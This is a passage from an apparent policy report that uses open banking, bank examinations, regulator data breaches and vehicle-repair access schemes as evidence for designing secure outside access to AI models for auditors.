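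The warning about phishing has proved the most accurate. More than two thirds of open banking fraud in early 2026 involved tricking the customer into paying. In one recent scam, a message offers a refund for a suspicious purchase, and the victim approves an outgoing payment that looks like an incoming one. None of the six safeguards stops this kind of fraud, because the third party has a licence and a valid certificate, and the deceived customer passes the bank's checks.

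Strong authentication is also weaker when everything it relies on is on one device. The Payments Association's *Key insights in navigating fraud in open banking* quotes Davey as saying that unauthorised fraud often begins with a stolen device. A thief who unlocks a phone may find both the banking app and the means to approve a payment.

The figures give less support to the fear of small companies. Some third parties have fraud rates well above average, but Delesalle and Davey found no pattern by size or known type of product. Some banks reported that monitoring the problem companies more closely had begun to reduce fraud. They could monitor these companies because each payment now carries the third party's identity, which scraping would have hidden.

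The official EU figures cover far more payments but give less detail on third parties. EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), from the EU's banking regulator and central bank, put fraudulent credit transfers, meaning payments from one bank account to another, at €2.5 billion in 2024. This was 24% more than in 2023 but only about 0.001% of the value of all credit transfers. Card fraud came to €1.3 billion, or 0.033% of card spending. None of the report's charts or tables separates payments that a third party started, so a rise in fraud through open banking could go unnoticed among billions of ordinary transfers. Full data begin only in 2022, after the new system had started, so they can't be used to compare fraud before and after.

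The EU figures offer some evidence on whether strong authentication reduces fraud. Card fraud rates were about 17 times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication may not be required, than for domestic payments, though payments abroad may be riskier for other reasons. Credit transfers with strong authentication had more fraud than those without it, probably because banks apply it to riskier transfers. Fraud that relied on deceiving the customer made up 74% of credit transfer fraud by value in 2024, up from 65% in 2023.

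### Stolen data and faulty interfaces

The fraud figures do not capture the theft of data from companies that only read account data, because those companies move no money. This is a serious gap in using open banking to judge AI audits, since an evaluator is more like a company that reads data than one that makes payments. EU law requires licensed companies to report major security incidents to regulators, but regulators do not routinely publish the reports company by company.

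In July 2020 Dave, an American cash-advance app that connected to customers' bank accounts, disclosed that a break-in at a former contractor had exposed the names, birth dates, contact details and scrambled passwords of about 7.5 million users. Dave said the thieves did not get bank account numbers or transaction records. The case supports the warning that companies further down the chain would expose data, though the United States had no open banking mandate at the time.

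Evidence about the interfaces is also incomplete. Hacquebord and colleagues showed that badly built interfaces were common before the deadline, and a password in a server log is a security risk even if no one has stolen it. In Britain, unauthorised fraud stood at 7 per 100,000 payments in early 2026, so it is unlikely that criminals have been emptying accounts on a large scale through API flaws. They could still have copied account histories without being detected.

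### The United States

The United States still has no working mandate, although Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to their financial data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule to implement it in October 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*, the rule covers banks with at least $850 million in assets and some other companies. It would require them to give authorised third parties 24 months of transactions, the terms of each account and personal account information. It would also ban fees for access and require an interface that does not rely on the customer's password.

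Banking plaintiffs sued on the day the CFPB adopted the rule. American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees* describes banks' arguments that they should be able to recover the cost of protecting shared data, and that the statute gives rights to consumers, not to the middlemen who collect their data. Banks also worry about who pays after a breach. Under American law, a bank must generally reimburse a customer for an unauthorised transfer even if the thief got the details from another company. The rule gave banks no general right to recover that money, whereas PSD2 requires a payment company at fault to compensate the bank.

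After the change of administration, the CFPB asked the court to strike down its own rule, which it called "unlawful", Payments Dive reported. In July 2025 it chose to rewrite the rule instead. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* suggests that lobbying by data aggregators may have contributed to the decision, after some banks said they would charge high fees for access. The bureau asked for comments on fees, threats to security and privacy, and who may act for a consumer.

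A federal court then barred the CFPB from enforcing the existing rule, and its first deadline, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) calls it "a rule that exists on paper, but not in practice". In August the bureau sent a new proposal to the White House for review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026). The text was not yet public. An earlier law firm analysis, cited in PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center of Section 1033 Fight*, suggested that banks might have to answer a certain number of requests for free and could charge for the rest.

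The CFPB has never been able to enforce the rule, so the rule can hardly have forced the sharing that led to past data thefts. American consumers share data because they want the apps, and many did so by handing over their passwords. Critics still blame the rule. Marchand (2026), in *Your bank data are being stolen because regulators won't let banks protect it*, argues that forced sharing with aggregators has raised the risk of identity theft.

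The dispute over fees also helps distinguish security concerns from commercial ones. PYMNTS's *Data Aggregators Push Secure Access as Rule 1033 Rewrite Looms* notes that JPMorgan's agreements with aggregators include payment for access to customer data. A bank that will sell access presumably thinks it can manage the security risk. Some of the fee may pay for a secure interface, which is a reasonable cost to recover but not a reason to refuse access altogether.

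### What carries over to AI

Most of the mechanisms used in open banking would suit an audit interface. A regulator could license evaluators, and each could identify itself with a certificate. The developer could issue a token that allowed, say, access to log-probabilities from one model for 20 business days but no fine-tuning. The expiry date would deal with forgotten accounts, which Hurel and colleagues list as a risk. The developer could use logs to identify an evaluator making an unusual number of requests and cut off only that evaluator. The rules would also need to specify who pays for a leak. PSD2 specified who pays for unauthorised payments, while the American rule largely left liability open.

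The case for a mandate is weaker for AI than for banking in one respect. Millions of people were already giving third parties their bank passwords, a dangerous practice that open banking replaced, so even an imperfect API could be an improvement. Outsiders have no comparable practice of logging in to AI developers' servers, so a law requiring deep access to models would in many cases create a route that did not exist before.

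Open banking also relies on the consent of customers, who choose to share their own data and bear much of the risk. With mandated access to AI models, the people whom criminals might attack with a stolen model have made no such choice, so a legislature or regulator has to weigh the risk on their behalf.

A low fraud rate is reassuring in banking because each case is small. The average fraudulent open banking payment in early 2026 was £676, and a bank can often refund it. With more than 40 million payments a month, banks can also see a problem growing and respond. Evaluations of frontier models, by contrast, are far too few to produce a meaningful incident rate, and a single theft could be catastrophic.

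The biggest difference is that a leak of bank data is easier to contain than a copied AI model. A bank customer can cancel an access token and change a password. The customer cannot retrieve data that a company or thief has already copied, but that data goes out of date, and each account history exposes mainly one customer. A copied model keeps working, and its developer cannot disable it.

An evaluator who uses a model on the developer's servers is closer to the budgeting app. The developer can withdraw the evaluator's login, and anyone who has stolen it keeps only what they have already collected. Open banking is therefore fair evidence that a company can manage many outsiders' logins through a controlled interface, but almost no evidence about handing over weights. It also cannot settle how much a developer would give away through an audit interface in ordinary use, because a model's answers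 can help a rival train a copy of the model, while a bank balance does not help anyone copy the bank.

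## Financial regulators as holders of secrets

Banks also have to open their own confidential records to government examiners. Official inspection of AI models would resemble this more closely than it would resemble open banking. Developers fear that an agency holding many companies' secrets will be easier to steal from than the companies themselves. In the past decade, hackers have stolen confidential material from two American financial regulators. A third regulator sought easier access to trading firms' source code but gave up after the firms objected.

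### How bank examination works

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises America's national banks. It had about 2,000 examiners for roughly 1,000 institutions in September 2025, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). The banks among them held two thirds of all American bank assets.

The law gives examiners "prompt and unrestricted access" to a bank's directors, employees and records, as the OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* explains. Every bank has a full examination, partly on its premises, at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months if it is sound and has less than $3 billion in assets. Teams of examiners work full time at the largest banks. The OCC periodically rotates the lead examiner to promote objectivity, according to its *Large Bank Supervision* (2018). American Banker's *Examiners in residence should be pulled out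 of megabanks* describes a review by foreign regulators that recommended moving resident examiners out of the biggest banks. That might make examiners more independent, but they would probably need banks to send them more documents.

Besides their accounts, banks give examiners the results of tests in which hired hackers try to break into their systems, descriptions of security weaknesses not yet fixed, and plans for replacing senior executives. Banks send some of this material through BankNet, the OCC's online portal, or through a separate system for large files. They have also sent it by email, which leaves a copy in the examiner's mailbox.

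Confidentiality rules also apply to the bank. The OCC's examination reports and letters remain the agency's property, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) a bank generally cannot disclose them without its written permission. The OCC (2026) says the rules are meant to protect exempt information, such as its conclusions about the banks it supervises. They discourage insiders from disclosing this information but do not prevent hackers from stealing it.

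### The email breach at the OCC

On 11 February 2025 Microsoft, which hosted the OCC's email system, warned the agency of unusual activity in it. An intruder was using a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. The account had administrator privileges that let it open employees' mailboxes. The OCC disabled the account the next day.

The intruder had been reading emails for about 21 months, since May 2023. Banking Dive reported a total of roughly 150,000 emails from more than 100 accounts, including those of senior deputy comptrollers. The agency, which examines how well banks detect intrusions, did not discover this one itself.

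In its first public notice of the breach, on 26 February, the OCC (2025) reported "no indication of any impact to the financial sector". Six weeks later, the OCC (2025) told Congress that the breached emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Some banks learned from the press how serious the breach was. The OCC and other regulators require banks to report a serious computer incident within 36 hours of identifying it.

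The harm is still hard to measure. In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) wrote that investigators had found no sign that the intruder had moved into its other systems. The agency was still reviewing the stolen emails and checking whether any had appeared on criminal marketplaces. Its notices describe no later attack that used the material against a bank. But a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to use such material quietly, and in April 2025 the intruder's identity was still unknown.

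Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* that JPMorgan Chase and BNY had stopped sending the OCC information electronically. Bank of America reportedly did the same. Citigroup kept sending information electronically, possibly because it was under an OCC order and had less freedom to resist, though a source told Banking Dive that it had not been in the habit of emailing classified information. The OCC's on-site examiners kept their access throughout, so the banks had cut off the transfer of copies but not in-person examination.

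In SIFMA's *Data Security Reforms for Federal Financial Regulators (Joint Trades)* (2025), four trade associations then asked the Treasury for changes that would keep sensitive data on banks' own systems, where examiners could read it on computers that restricted downloading, copying and printing. They also complained that some examiners kept requesting sensitive files through the usual channels while the OCC's headquarters was still investigating. Banks reported receiving about 100 requests for information before an examination and another 75 to 100 during it, and a quarter of the later requests duplicated those of other agencies.

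The associations' security argument was sound, although they had a commercial interest in lighter supervision and the same letter asked for fewer separate examinations. They also cited an inspector general's finding that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau lacked controls to limit access to confidential supervisory information. The inspector general had investigated after a 2023 breach that a better firewall would not have prevented, in which an employee forwarded data on about 256,000 consumers to a personal email account.

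The regulators largely accepted the banks' main request in July 2026. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) allows banks to identify documents they consider highly sensitive, such as network diagrams and detailed results of break-in tests. Examiners will then consider reading them at the bank, viewing them on the bank's systems, or accepting redacted versions. The agencies also promised to tell banks about a breach within 72 hours of determining that it affects them.

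Examiners can still take a copy, with their superiors' approval, if they need it for the official record. The statement gives banks no legally enforceable rights. In ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026), Paul Benda of the American Bankers Association nevertheless welcomes the effort to keep such material within banks' own systems where possible. The OCC has also tightened its email system's settings and begun to align its own security controls with the programme it uses to examine banks.

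The breach is strong evidence that a regulator can become a weak point. It doesn't show that regulators are less secure than the companies they oversee, because banks get hacked too. In 2014, hackers stole contact details for 76 million households and 7 million small businesses from JPMorgan.

### Trading on stolen EDGAR filings

Companies listed on American stock exchanges file their financial reports through EDGAR, a system run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Almost everything in EDGAR becomes public, but it needs to stay secret until then. Someone who reads a company's results early can buy or sell its shares before the price moves.

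Companies could submit a test filing to check that the system would accept their documents. They should have used dummy data, but a person familiar with the system, quoted by Fortune (2017), said a couple had put in real information. Hackers used a flaw in the test system to read unpublished filings. FIA's *SEC hacked* (2017) reports that the SEC discovered the intrusion in 2016 and fixed the flaw, but realised only in August 2017 that the hackers might have traded on what they found. Jay Clayton, the SEC's chairman, disclosed the breach the following month.

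In January 2019 the SEC sued a Ukrainian hacker, six traders and two companies. It alleged that they had traded ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016 and made at least $4.1 million. Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges against two men and alleged that the wider hacking conspiracy ran from February 2016 to March 2017.

In one theft, according to prosecutors, the hackers copied a test filing six minutes after a company uploaded it at 3.32 p.m. on 19 May 2016. Between 3.42 and 3.59 a trader bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares. The company announced strong results at 4.02, and the trader sold the shares over the next day for a profit of more than $270,000. A rule requiring the SEC to delete test filings at the end of each day would not have prevented this theft.

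The SEC's first public account of its breach, like the OCC's, understated the damage. The SEC initially believed that the hackers had not obtained personal information, according to a statement quoted in Law360's *Making Sense of the SEC Data Breach*. Clayton corrected this within two weeks of disclosing the breach, after investigators found the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of two people in a stolen filing.

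Fortune (2017) reported that congressional auditors had warned the SEC in July 2017 that it did not always fully encrypt sensitive information, used unsupported software and had misconfigured its firewalls. After the breach the SEC hired more security staff. In 2018 it stopped asking for Social Security numbers and birth dates on several forms, and in 2025 it began requiring everyone who files to log in individually with a second proof of identity.

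EDGAR is the clearest case of criminals profiting from a regulator's poor security. But the SEC had already accused the same hacker of breaking into newswires, private services that companies had themselves chosen and paid to distribute their press releases. It put the profits from that scheme at more than $100 million, roughly 25 times what it alleged from the EDGAR hack.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

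During the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators needed months to work out what had happened because each exchange kept its own records. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database that follows every order in American shares and options and links it to a customer.

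The plan that the SEC approved in 2016 included customers' names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers, and called for a system that could support at least 3,000 users at the SEC and the self-regulatory bodies. Brokers and civil liberties groups objected that this would create an exceptionally attractive target for identity thieves. Firms also worried that a thief could work out their trading strategies from the orders. The EDGAR breach became public about eight weeks before the exchanges had to start reporting. BenefitsPRO's *SEC chief reveals cybersecurity breach* (2017) reported that Clayton, in the statement disclosing the breach, called cybersecurity "a key element" in the database's development.

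In March 2020 the SEC allowed the operators to leave out Social Security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers. A broker instead converts the customer's Social Security number into a coded value and sends that value to a separate part of the system, which converts it into a customer identifier. Each person has the same identifier at every broker, so an investigator can follow one trader across several firms without the database holding the Social Security number.

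The database still collected names, addresses and years of birth. In February 2025 the SEC removed the requirement to report these for most individual American customers. Investigators who need to know who is behind an identifier now have to ask the broker. This slows some investigations but leaves the names spread across the brokers that already hold them.

The SEC made these cuts because it feared a theft from the database, so they are weak evidence of how often regulators lose data. They show that a regulator can sometimes collect less data and still keep most of an oversight tool's function. The database still holds the orders in one place, and a thief who took them could learn a great deal about how large firms trade.

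In 2020 the SEC also proposed making investigators do most of their analysis in secure workspaces, where the operators could monitor them and limit downloads. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. AI researchers suggest some similar arrangements for deep access to models, but the SEC's version never took effect, so it provides no evidence on how well they work.

### Regulation AT and trading firms' source code

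The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, came closest to mandating access to a working model. In November 2015 it proposed Regulation AT, a set of rules for automated trading. A trading firm's source code determines what its computers buy or sell, when and at what price. A competitor with a copy could imitate the firm's strategy or trade against it.

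Firms covered by the proposal would have had to keep a repository of the code they used and every change to it. They would also have had to let the CFTC and the Department of Justice inspect the repository, as they already did with ordinary business records. The CFTC reasoned that a faulty program can disrupt a market in seconds, and that investigators may need the exact version that was running at the time.

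The CFTC could already demand code with a subpoena. A firm that thinks a subpoena goes too far can refuse to comply, and the agency must then persuade a federal court to enforce it. Regulation AT would have removed that step. Firms and their trade associations argued that this would violate their rights over valuable private property. A trade secret loses its legal protection once it becomes public, and an official who had studied several firms' code might later work for one of their rivals.

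They also doubted that the government could keep the code safe. Months earlier, the US personnel office had disclosed the theft of background-check records on more than 21 million people. The proposal would have left the repositories with the firms, but it did not settle whether inspectors would read the code there or take copies away, and much of the security risk depended on this.

The CFTC revised the proposal in November 2016 so that its staff would need either a subpoena or a "special call" approved by the commissioners to obtain a firm's code. This would have made casual inspections less likely, but a firm would still have had no court hearing before handing over its code. Commissioner Christopher Giancarlo voted against the revision, complaining that it did not commit the agency to safeguards such as reading code at the owner's premises on offline computers.

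Giancarlo became the CFTC's chairman in 2017, and the agency never adopted the rule. It withdrew Regulation AT in June 2020 and proposed principles in its place, which it adopted that December. The principles require futures exchanges to have rules that prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, but they give the CFTC no new access to source code.

No inspector ever read code under Regulation AT, so the case provides no evidence about leaks. It does show how a demand for source code can provoke political opposition. The regulator asked for firms' most valuable property without specifying how it would protect it, and the resulting opposition, along with a change of leadership, helped defeat the rule. Better security would have met only some of the objections, because firms would still have wanted a court to review each demand. The European Commission could face both objections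 if it uses its power to request source code from AI developers.

### Stored copies and live access

At the OCC and the SEC, hackers took copies that were already on the regulator's computers. Neither agency reported that hackers had used its connections to break into a bank or a listed company. The forwarded consumer data was also a copy. These cases therefore support the claim that an overseer becomes a weak point mainly where it collects and keeps files.

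Stored copies are dangerous partly because they accumulate. An OCC examiner might have needed a document for only a week, but the intruder could still read it in a mailbox months later. An agency that supervises 1,000 banks also holds in one place documents that a thief would otherwise have to steal from each bank.

With live access, the examiner reads documents or runs tests on the company's own system. The company can log what the examiner does, block downloads and cancel a stolen login.

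A thief can still do serious damage before that happens. Robertson and colleagues note that in December 2024 the US Treasury revealed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had entered its network through a supplier. The hackers had stolen a digital key that the supplier used for remote technical support, which let them control Treasury employees' computers and read unclassified documents. They could do this whether or not the supplier held copies of those documents. A support technician needs much broader control of a computer than an examiner who reads files, so giving examiners narrow permissions would reduce this risk but not remove it.

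Live access also gives the company more power over its overseer. A bank that holds the only copy of a document could alter it or make it hard to find, and a regulator that wants to fine the bank needs evidence that will stand up in court. The banks' decision to stop electronic transfers in 2025 was reasonable, but David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, told Bloomberg that it signalled "a fundamental breakdown" of the agency's examination authority. A mandate for on-site review of AI models would need a way to preserve evidence, such as a tamper-proof log or a sealed copy held by a third party.

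Examiners create some secrets themselves. An OCC report that describes a weakness in a bank's defences is sensitive even if the examiner never removes any of the bank's files, and the agency has to keep the report to check that the bank has fixed the weakness. Similarly, an AI evaluator who works entirely on a developer's servers would still leave knowing which prompts defeat the model's safeguards.

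## Repair of electronics and vehicles

Repair laws require manufacturers to share parts, tools and information with repair shops they did not choose and often compete with. Manufacturers object that sharing these would also help hackers and thieves. They have offered little evidence of this for phones and computers. The objection is stronger for cars, because thieves have stolen vehicles with key-programming tools made for repairers and with key codes from manufacturers' records. Carmakers and repairers have responded with registers of vetted technicians, an idea that also appears in proposals for AI evaluators.

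### What repairers ask for

Independent repairers want genuine spare parts, service manuals, diagnostic software and a way to pair new parts with devices. Manufacturers opposed sharing these on security grounds in their submissions to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency.

Manufacturers worry that outsiders will damage security features while fitting parts. Microsoft said that repairs by outsiders could compromise the hardware that protects a user's data and checks a device's integrity when it starts up. The computing trade association CompTIA argued that technical information in manuals could help criminals get around a product's protections, harming everyone who shared a network with it.

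Diagnostic software reads fault codes and tests components. According to CompTIA, many remote diagnostic tools can access everything on a device, including the owner's files. Microsoft, which makes the Xbox, said unrestricted access to such tools would also make it easier to defeat anti-piracy controls. The company presented this alongside the other risks, though it is mainly a commercial one.

The most contentious item is pairing, in which some manufacturers use software to tie a part to one device, so a replacement doesn't work fully until the manufacturer's software accepts it. iFixit, a company that sells parts and publishes repair guides, reported that an iPhone lost a display feature after someone fitted a genuine screen from an identical phone. Carmakers also pair some components with a single vehicle. Pairing can deter theft, since a stolen airbag is worth less if it won't work in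 another car, but the FTC thought manufacturers could probably get that benefit without making independent repair so much harder.

A manual that explains how to remove a screen is of little use to a hacker. Software that changes what a device will accept is more dangerous, because anyone with a copy may be able to use it on other people's devices. Granting some requests would improve security. A reseller of used servers told the FTC that manufacturers such as IBM withheld updates to built-in software from owners who had not bought a maintenance contract. These updates often fix security flaws, so withholding them can leave equipment easier to attack.

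### The FTC's inquiry

In March 2019 the FTC asked the public for research on repair restrictions, including data on the risks of repairs by consumers and independent shops. It received 22 responses, most of which contained opinion rather than research, and 68 further comments. In July it held a half-day workshop where manufacturers, repairers, state legislators and security experts debated the issue. FTC staff also asked manufacturers for data in private meetings.

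The resulting report, *Nixing the Fix*, appeared in May 2021 with the support of every commissioner (Wack, 2023). The FTC said it had found "scant evidence to support manufacturers' justifications for repair restrictions". It had no empirical evidence that independent shops were either more or less likely than authorised ones to compromise or misuse customers' data. To support their warnings about injuries, manufacturers had cited one incident, in which a phone overheated on an Australian flight in 2011 after an unauthorised repair.

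Manufacturers had a strong motive to present any better evidence of harm they had, and the FTC had asked them for it directly. Their failure to do so weakens their case, but it doesn't prove that independent repair is safe. The FTC ran no tests of its own, and a representative of the Consumer Technology Association said at the workshop that he knew of no study comparing the quality or security of authorised and independent repairs. If nobody had studied the question, the lack of evidence is a poor guide to how often independent shops misuse data.

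In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed 4,301 reports of incidents that allegedly involved third-party servicing of medical devices. Only three contained enough information to conclude that servicing had caused or contributed to a death. The agency concluded that it could not tell whether there was a widespread problem, though a trade association for independent servicers treated the result as evidence of safety.

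In late 2021, researchers at the University of Guelph in Canada took laptops that secretly recorded activity to 16 repair shops in Ontario. Of the 12 overnight repairs that produced usable logs, six showed that technicians had looked at personal data, and two of those six showed that they had also copied it. The sample is too small to compare authorised shops with independent ones, but it suggests that misuse can be common without customers noticing or reporting it. An AI developer that keeps no detailed logs of what evaluators do could likewise miss misuse by evaluators.

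### Security exemptions in state laws

By July 2026, 13 US states had passed some form of repair law, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The laws cover different products and give manufacturers different exemptions. The exemptions for electronics often protect passwords, anti-theft locks and other security features.

New York's legislature passed a bill in 2022 that would have required manufacturers to supply what repairers needed to reset a device's security lock. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Apple and Google, pressed Governor Kathy Hochul for changes. Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to drop the requirement to provide passwords, security codes or materials for overriding security features. The changes also excluded equipment sold only to businesses or governments. Hochul said the original bill had technical problems that could have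 put safety and security at risk.

Apple backed California's repair law in 2023 on the condition that the law not force manufacturers to let repairers disable security features, many of which protect against theft. Apple thus accepted that it could supply parts, tools and manuals to shops outside its network if the law left those features in place.

An exemption for locks is easier to defend than a refusal to share anything. Someone who brings in a locked phone may have stolen it, and a shop that could unlock any phone would be valuable to thieves. But the exemption also hurts refurbishers, who receive many locked devices from people who gave them away legitimately but can't be traced. A secure process for checking ownership could help, but New York's amendment removed the duty to unlock devices and did not create such a process.

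These laws have not yet produced much evidence about security. The first lawsuit under Colorado's law came only in 2026, and Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026) reports no earlier enforcement in any state. Some manufacturers may therefore have shared less than the laws require, in which case a lack of attacks would not show that full compliance is safe.

### Remote access to cars in Massachusetts

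Someone who hacks a moving car could kill people, so carmakers have a stronger reason for caution than phone makers. The main dispute is over telematics, the wireless link through which a car reports faults and other information to its manufacturer. Carmakers can use this information to direct owners to their own dealers, while independent garages usually can't get it until the car is in the workshop.

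Massachusetts voters approved a law on telematics in November 2020, with 74% in favour, according to the *Statement on Ruling Upholding Massachusetts Auto Right to Repair Law* by Secure Repairs, a group of security professionals who support independent repair. The law requires any car with telematics to have an "inter-operable, standardized and open access platform". The platform must give owners mechanical data through a mobile app and let them share it with a garage they choose, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins.

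The law also stops carmakers from deciding who may use a vehicle's diagnostic system. It allows an authorisation scheme only if it is the same for every make and a body unaffiliated with any manufacturer runs it. This is a sensible way to stop a company from citing security to shut out competitors. But no such body existed when the law passed, and carmakers had little time to build the platform because the law applied to cars from the 2022 model year.

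The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, sued within weeks, arguing that the state law conflicted with federal vehicle safety law. Subaru and Kia switched off telematics in new cars sold in Massachusetts instead of building the platform. Owners lost services such as automatic emergency calls, and independent garages gained no data.

In June 2023 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told carmakers that federal law overrode the Massachusetts requirements. It warned that open remote access could let an attacker control the steering, acceleration or brakes of many vehicles at once. It said that switching off telematics would also be dangerous, because the data can help identify safety defects.

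Two months later NHTSA changed its position. After discussions with the state's attorney general, it said that carmakers could comply by giving owners and garages access over a short-range wireless connection such as Bluetooth. It still opposed open access from long distances and wanted to give carmakers time to develop a secure system. An attacker who has to be near a car cannot easily hijack thousands of them, so this design removes the worst risk while keeping most of the benefit for repairers. A regulator of AI models could similarly require access at the developer's premises before requiring remote access.

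A federal judge dismissed the carmakers' challenge in February 2025. According to Law360's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Andrea Joy Campbell*, the judge interpreted the law's reach narrowly and found no clear conflict with federal law. The Alliance said the decision would "introduce potential security risks to our customers and their vehicles" (WBUR, 2025). Secure Repairs called the industry's warnings about hacking "empty arguments".

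The carmakers appealed. At a hearing in February 2026, one judge said she was "troubled" by aspects of the law (Bigelow, 2026, *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law*). The court urged both sides to find a technical solution through mediation, but the attorney general refused, partly because her office had no power to amend the statute. The court had still not ruled by late August (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026, *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision*).

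Maine is moving more slowly on a similar law, which its voters approved in 2023. According to Bigelow and Wilson, amendments in April 2026 created a commission to oversee compliance and gave carmakers until September 2027 to provide the platform. The Alliance is challenging that law too. In Congress, a House committee removed wireless access from a federal repair bill in May 2026 and kept only a duty to share the diagnostic and repair information that dealers receive.

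Six years after the Massachusetts vote, there has been no clear test of whether an open platform would lead to attacks. The dispute does show how much the wording of a mandate matters. The law specified who should get the data and what carmakers could not do, but it left the security design to the carmakers, who had an interest in saying that a secure design was impossible.

### Diagnostic ports and car theft

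The evidence on car theft is more concrete. European rules that applied to new models from 2009 required carmakers to give independent garages standardised access to repair information. Garages read a car's fault codes by plugging equipment into its diagnostic port. They also need to program new keys for owners who have lost theirs. Independent companies made tools for this work, and thieves obtained some of them.

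By 2012 thieves in Britain were using such tools to steal expensive cars, including many BMWs, without the owner's key. Carmakers pointed out that European rules required them to keep the port open to independent garages. In London, the Metropolitan Police recorded more than 6,000 keyless thefts of cars and vans in 2014, about 42% of all car and van thefts.

That figure covers several electronic methods of theft, so it cannot show how many cars would have been safe without the European rules. A toolmaker can also work out how a car accepts new keys by studying the car, without the manufacturer's help. BMW offered worried owners extra protection while leaving the port available to garages, which suggests that poor security in some cars contributed to the thefts. Even so, these thefts support the manufacturers' objection better than anything in the FTC's inquiry. Tools made for a legitimate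 repair also worked for thieves, and often nothing checked whether the user had the owner's permission.

Thieves still use key-programming devices to steal cars. In April 2026, federal prosecutors in Washington charged six people with conspiring to steal at least 20 cars and sell them in the United States and Ghana. Investigators were examining the group's links to more than 100 other thefts in the city (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, *International Car Theft Ring Busted*). WTOP (2026) reported that anyone could buy the devices online for a few hundred dollars. U.S. Attorney Jeanine Pirro called for legislation or a registration system that would limit them to people with a legitimate reason to own one.

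### How vetted access works

The European remedy is SERMI, a scheme that controls access to security-related repair information. It has five steps:

1. A national accreditation body approves inspection companies. In Spain this body is ENAC, which led the European working group that helped adapt the scheme to new EU legislation.
2. An inspection company checks a business and the employees who want access. ENAC's *The SERMI scheme for accessing vehicle security against theft information* explains that the scheme covers makers of diagnostic tools and software as well as garages.
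3. The identity company Digidentity runs a central "trust centre" that supplies the digital certificates. It also gives inspection companies the tools to invite employees and manage their authorisation, as described in Digidentity's *SERMI Information for Conformity Assessment Bodies*.
4. An employee presents a certificate to a carmaker to obtain restricted information about keys, ignition, door locks or the engine's control unit. In Britain, the garage must keep proof of ownership, the customer's identification and written authorisation for every such job, according to Garage Talk's *Garage Hive helps independents prepare for SERMI with new compliance tools*.
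5. If an employee or business loses its authorisation, the certificate stops working and carmakers can refuse further requests.

Before SERMI, carmakers ran their own approval schemes. A garage that worked on ten brands might have needed ten certificates, which Digidentity's *SERMI Information for Independent Operators (IOs)* describes as slow and expensive to obtain. SERMI uses one certificate for all brands, so the inspection company can cut off a dishonest technician everywhere at once. But a thief who fraudulently obtains a certificate can approach every carmaker in the scheme.

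The certificate covers only security-related information. According to IMI's *SERMI Explained*, technicians do not need one for routine servicing or standard diagnostics. A garage can diagnose a faulty sensor without passing the checks required to make a key. A similar rule for AI models would mean stricter vetting for evaluators who need a model without safeguards than for those who only need to send ordinary questions.

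Sweden was the first country to introduce SERMI, in October 2023, according to Insurance Edge's *SERMI Q&A By Repairify Sheds Light on New Regs* (2026). That was about 14 years after the earlier access rules began to apply to new models. Britain followed on 1 April 2026, but carmakers there can choose whether to take part, according to Tyre Trade News' *SERMI Arrives in UK Automotive Aftermarket*.

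The United States has had a registry of vetted locksmiths and technicians since 2007. The National Automotive Service Task Force (NASTF), a non-profit founded by carmakers and independent repair businesses, runs it. By January 2026, the programme included 10,753 people and 21 car brands, according to NASTF's *Bridging the Gap* (2026).

NASTF's *VSP Registry & Secure Data Release Model Terms and Conditions of Use* (2025) requires each applicant to undergo a criminal background check and work for a properly licensed business. NASTF gives each successful applicant a personal ID, which colleagues may not share. The ID lasts two years, and renewal requires a new background check. If a licence, insurance policy or other required document expires before then, the business has 15 days to replace it before losing access.

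To obtain a key code, the technician must be with the customer and the car, and must confirm who owns it. The technician may use the code once and may not store it or send it electronically. This rule avoids the build-up of old copies that worsened the OCC's email breach. But the rule depends on the technician's honesty, because a carmaker cannot easily tell whether a technician has written down a code.

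NASTF can audit members, who have seven days to answer its questions. If police or insurance investigators link a car theft to a member's ID, NASTF suspends the account immediately and without notice while the inquiry continues. It can also expel members who know of misuse and fail to report it. A suspended member can appeal to a seven-person committee that includes representatives of carmakers, repairers, locksmiths and toolmakers. Appeals matter because carmakers compete with many of these businesses and could benefit from a false accusation.

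A carmaker can check a request against facts about the vehicle and its owner. AI evaluators would be harder to check this way, because a question about how to make a pathogen looks much the same whether the person asking wants to test a model or misuse it. Vetting them would have to rely more on agreeing on a test plan and monitoring whether they kept to it.

### How well vetting has worked

The best evidence comes from a 2018 audit of the American registry, in which NASTF flagged about 1,300 of 6,000 accounts because members had shared their credentials or failed to keep proper identification paperwork. NASTF suspended hundreds of them, as FenderBender's *NASTF working to stop VSP code sharing* (2018) reported.

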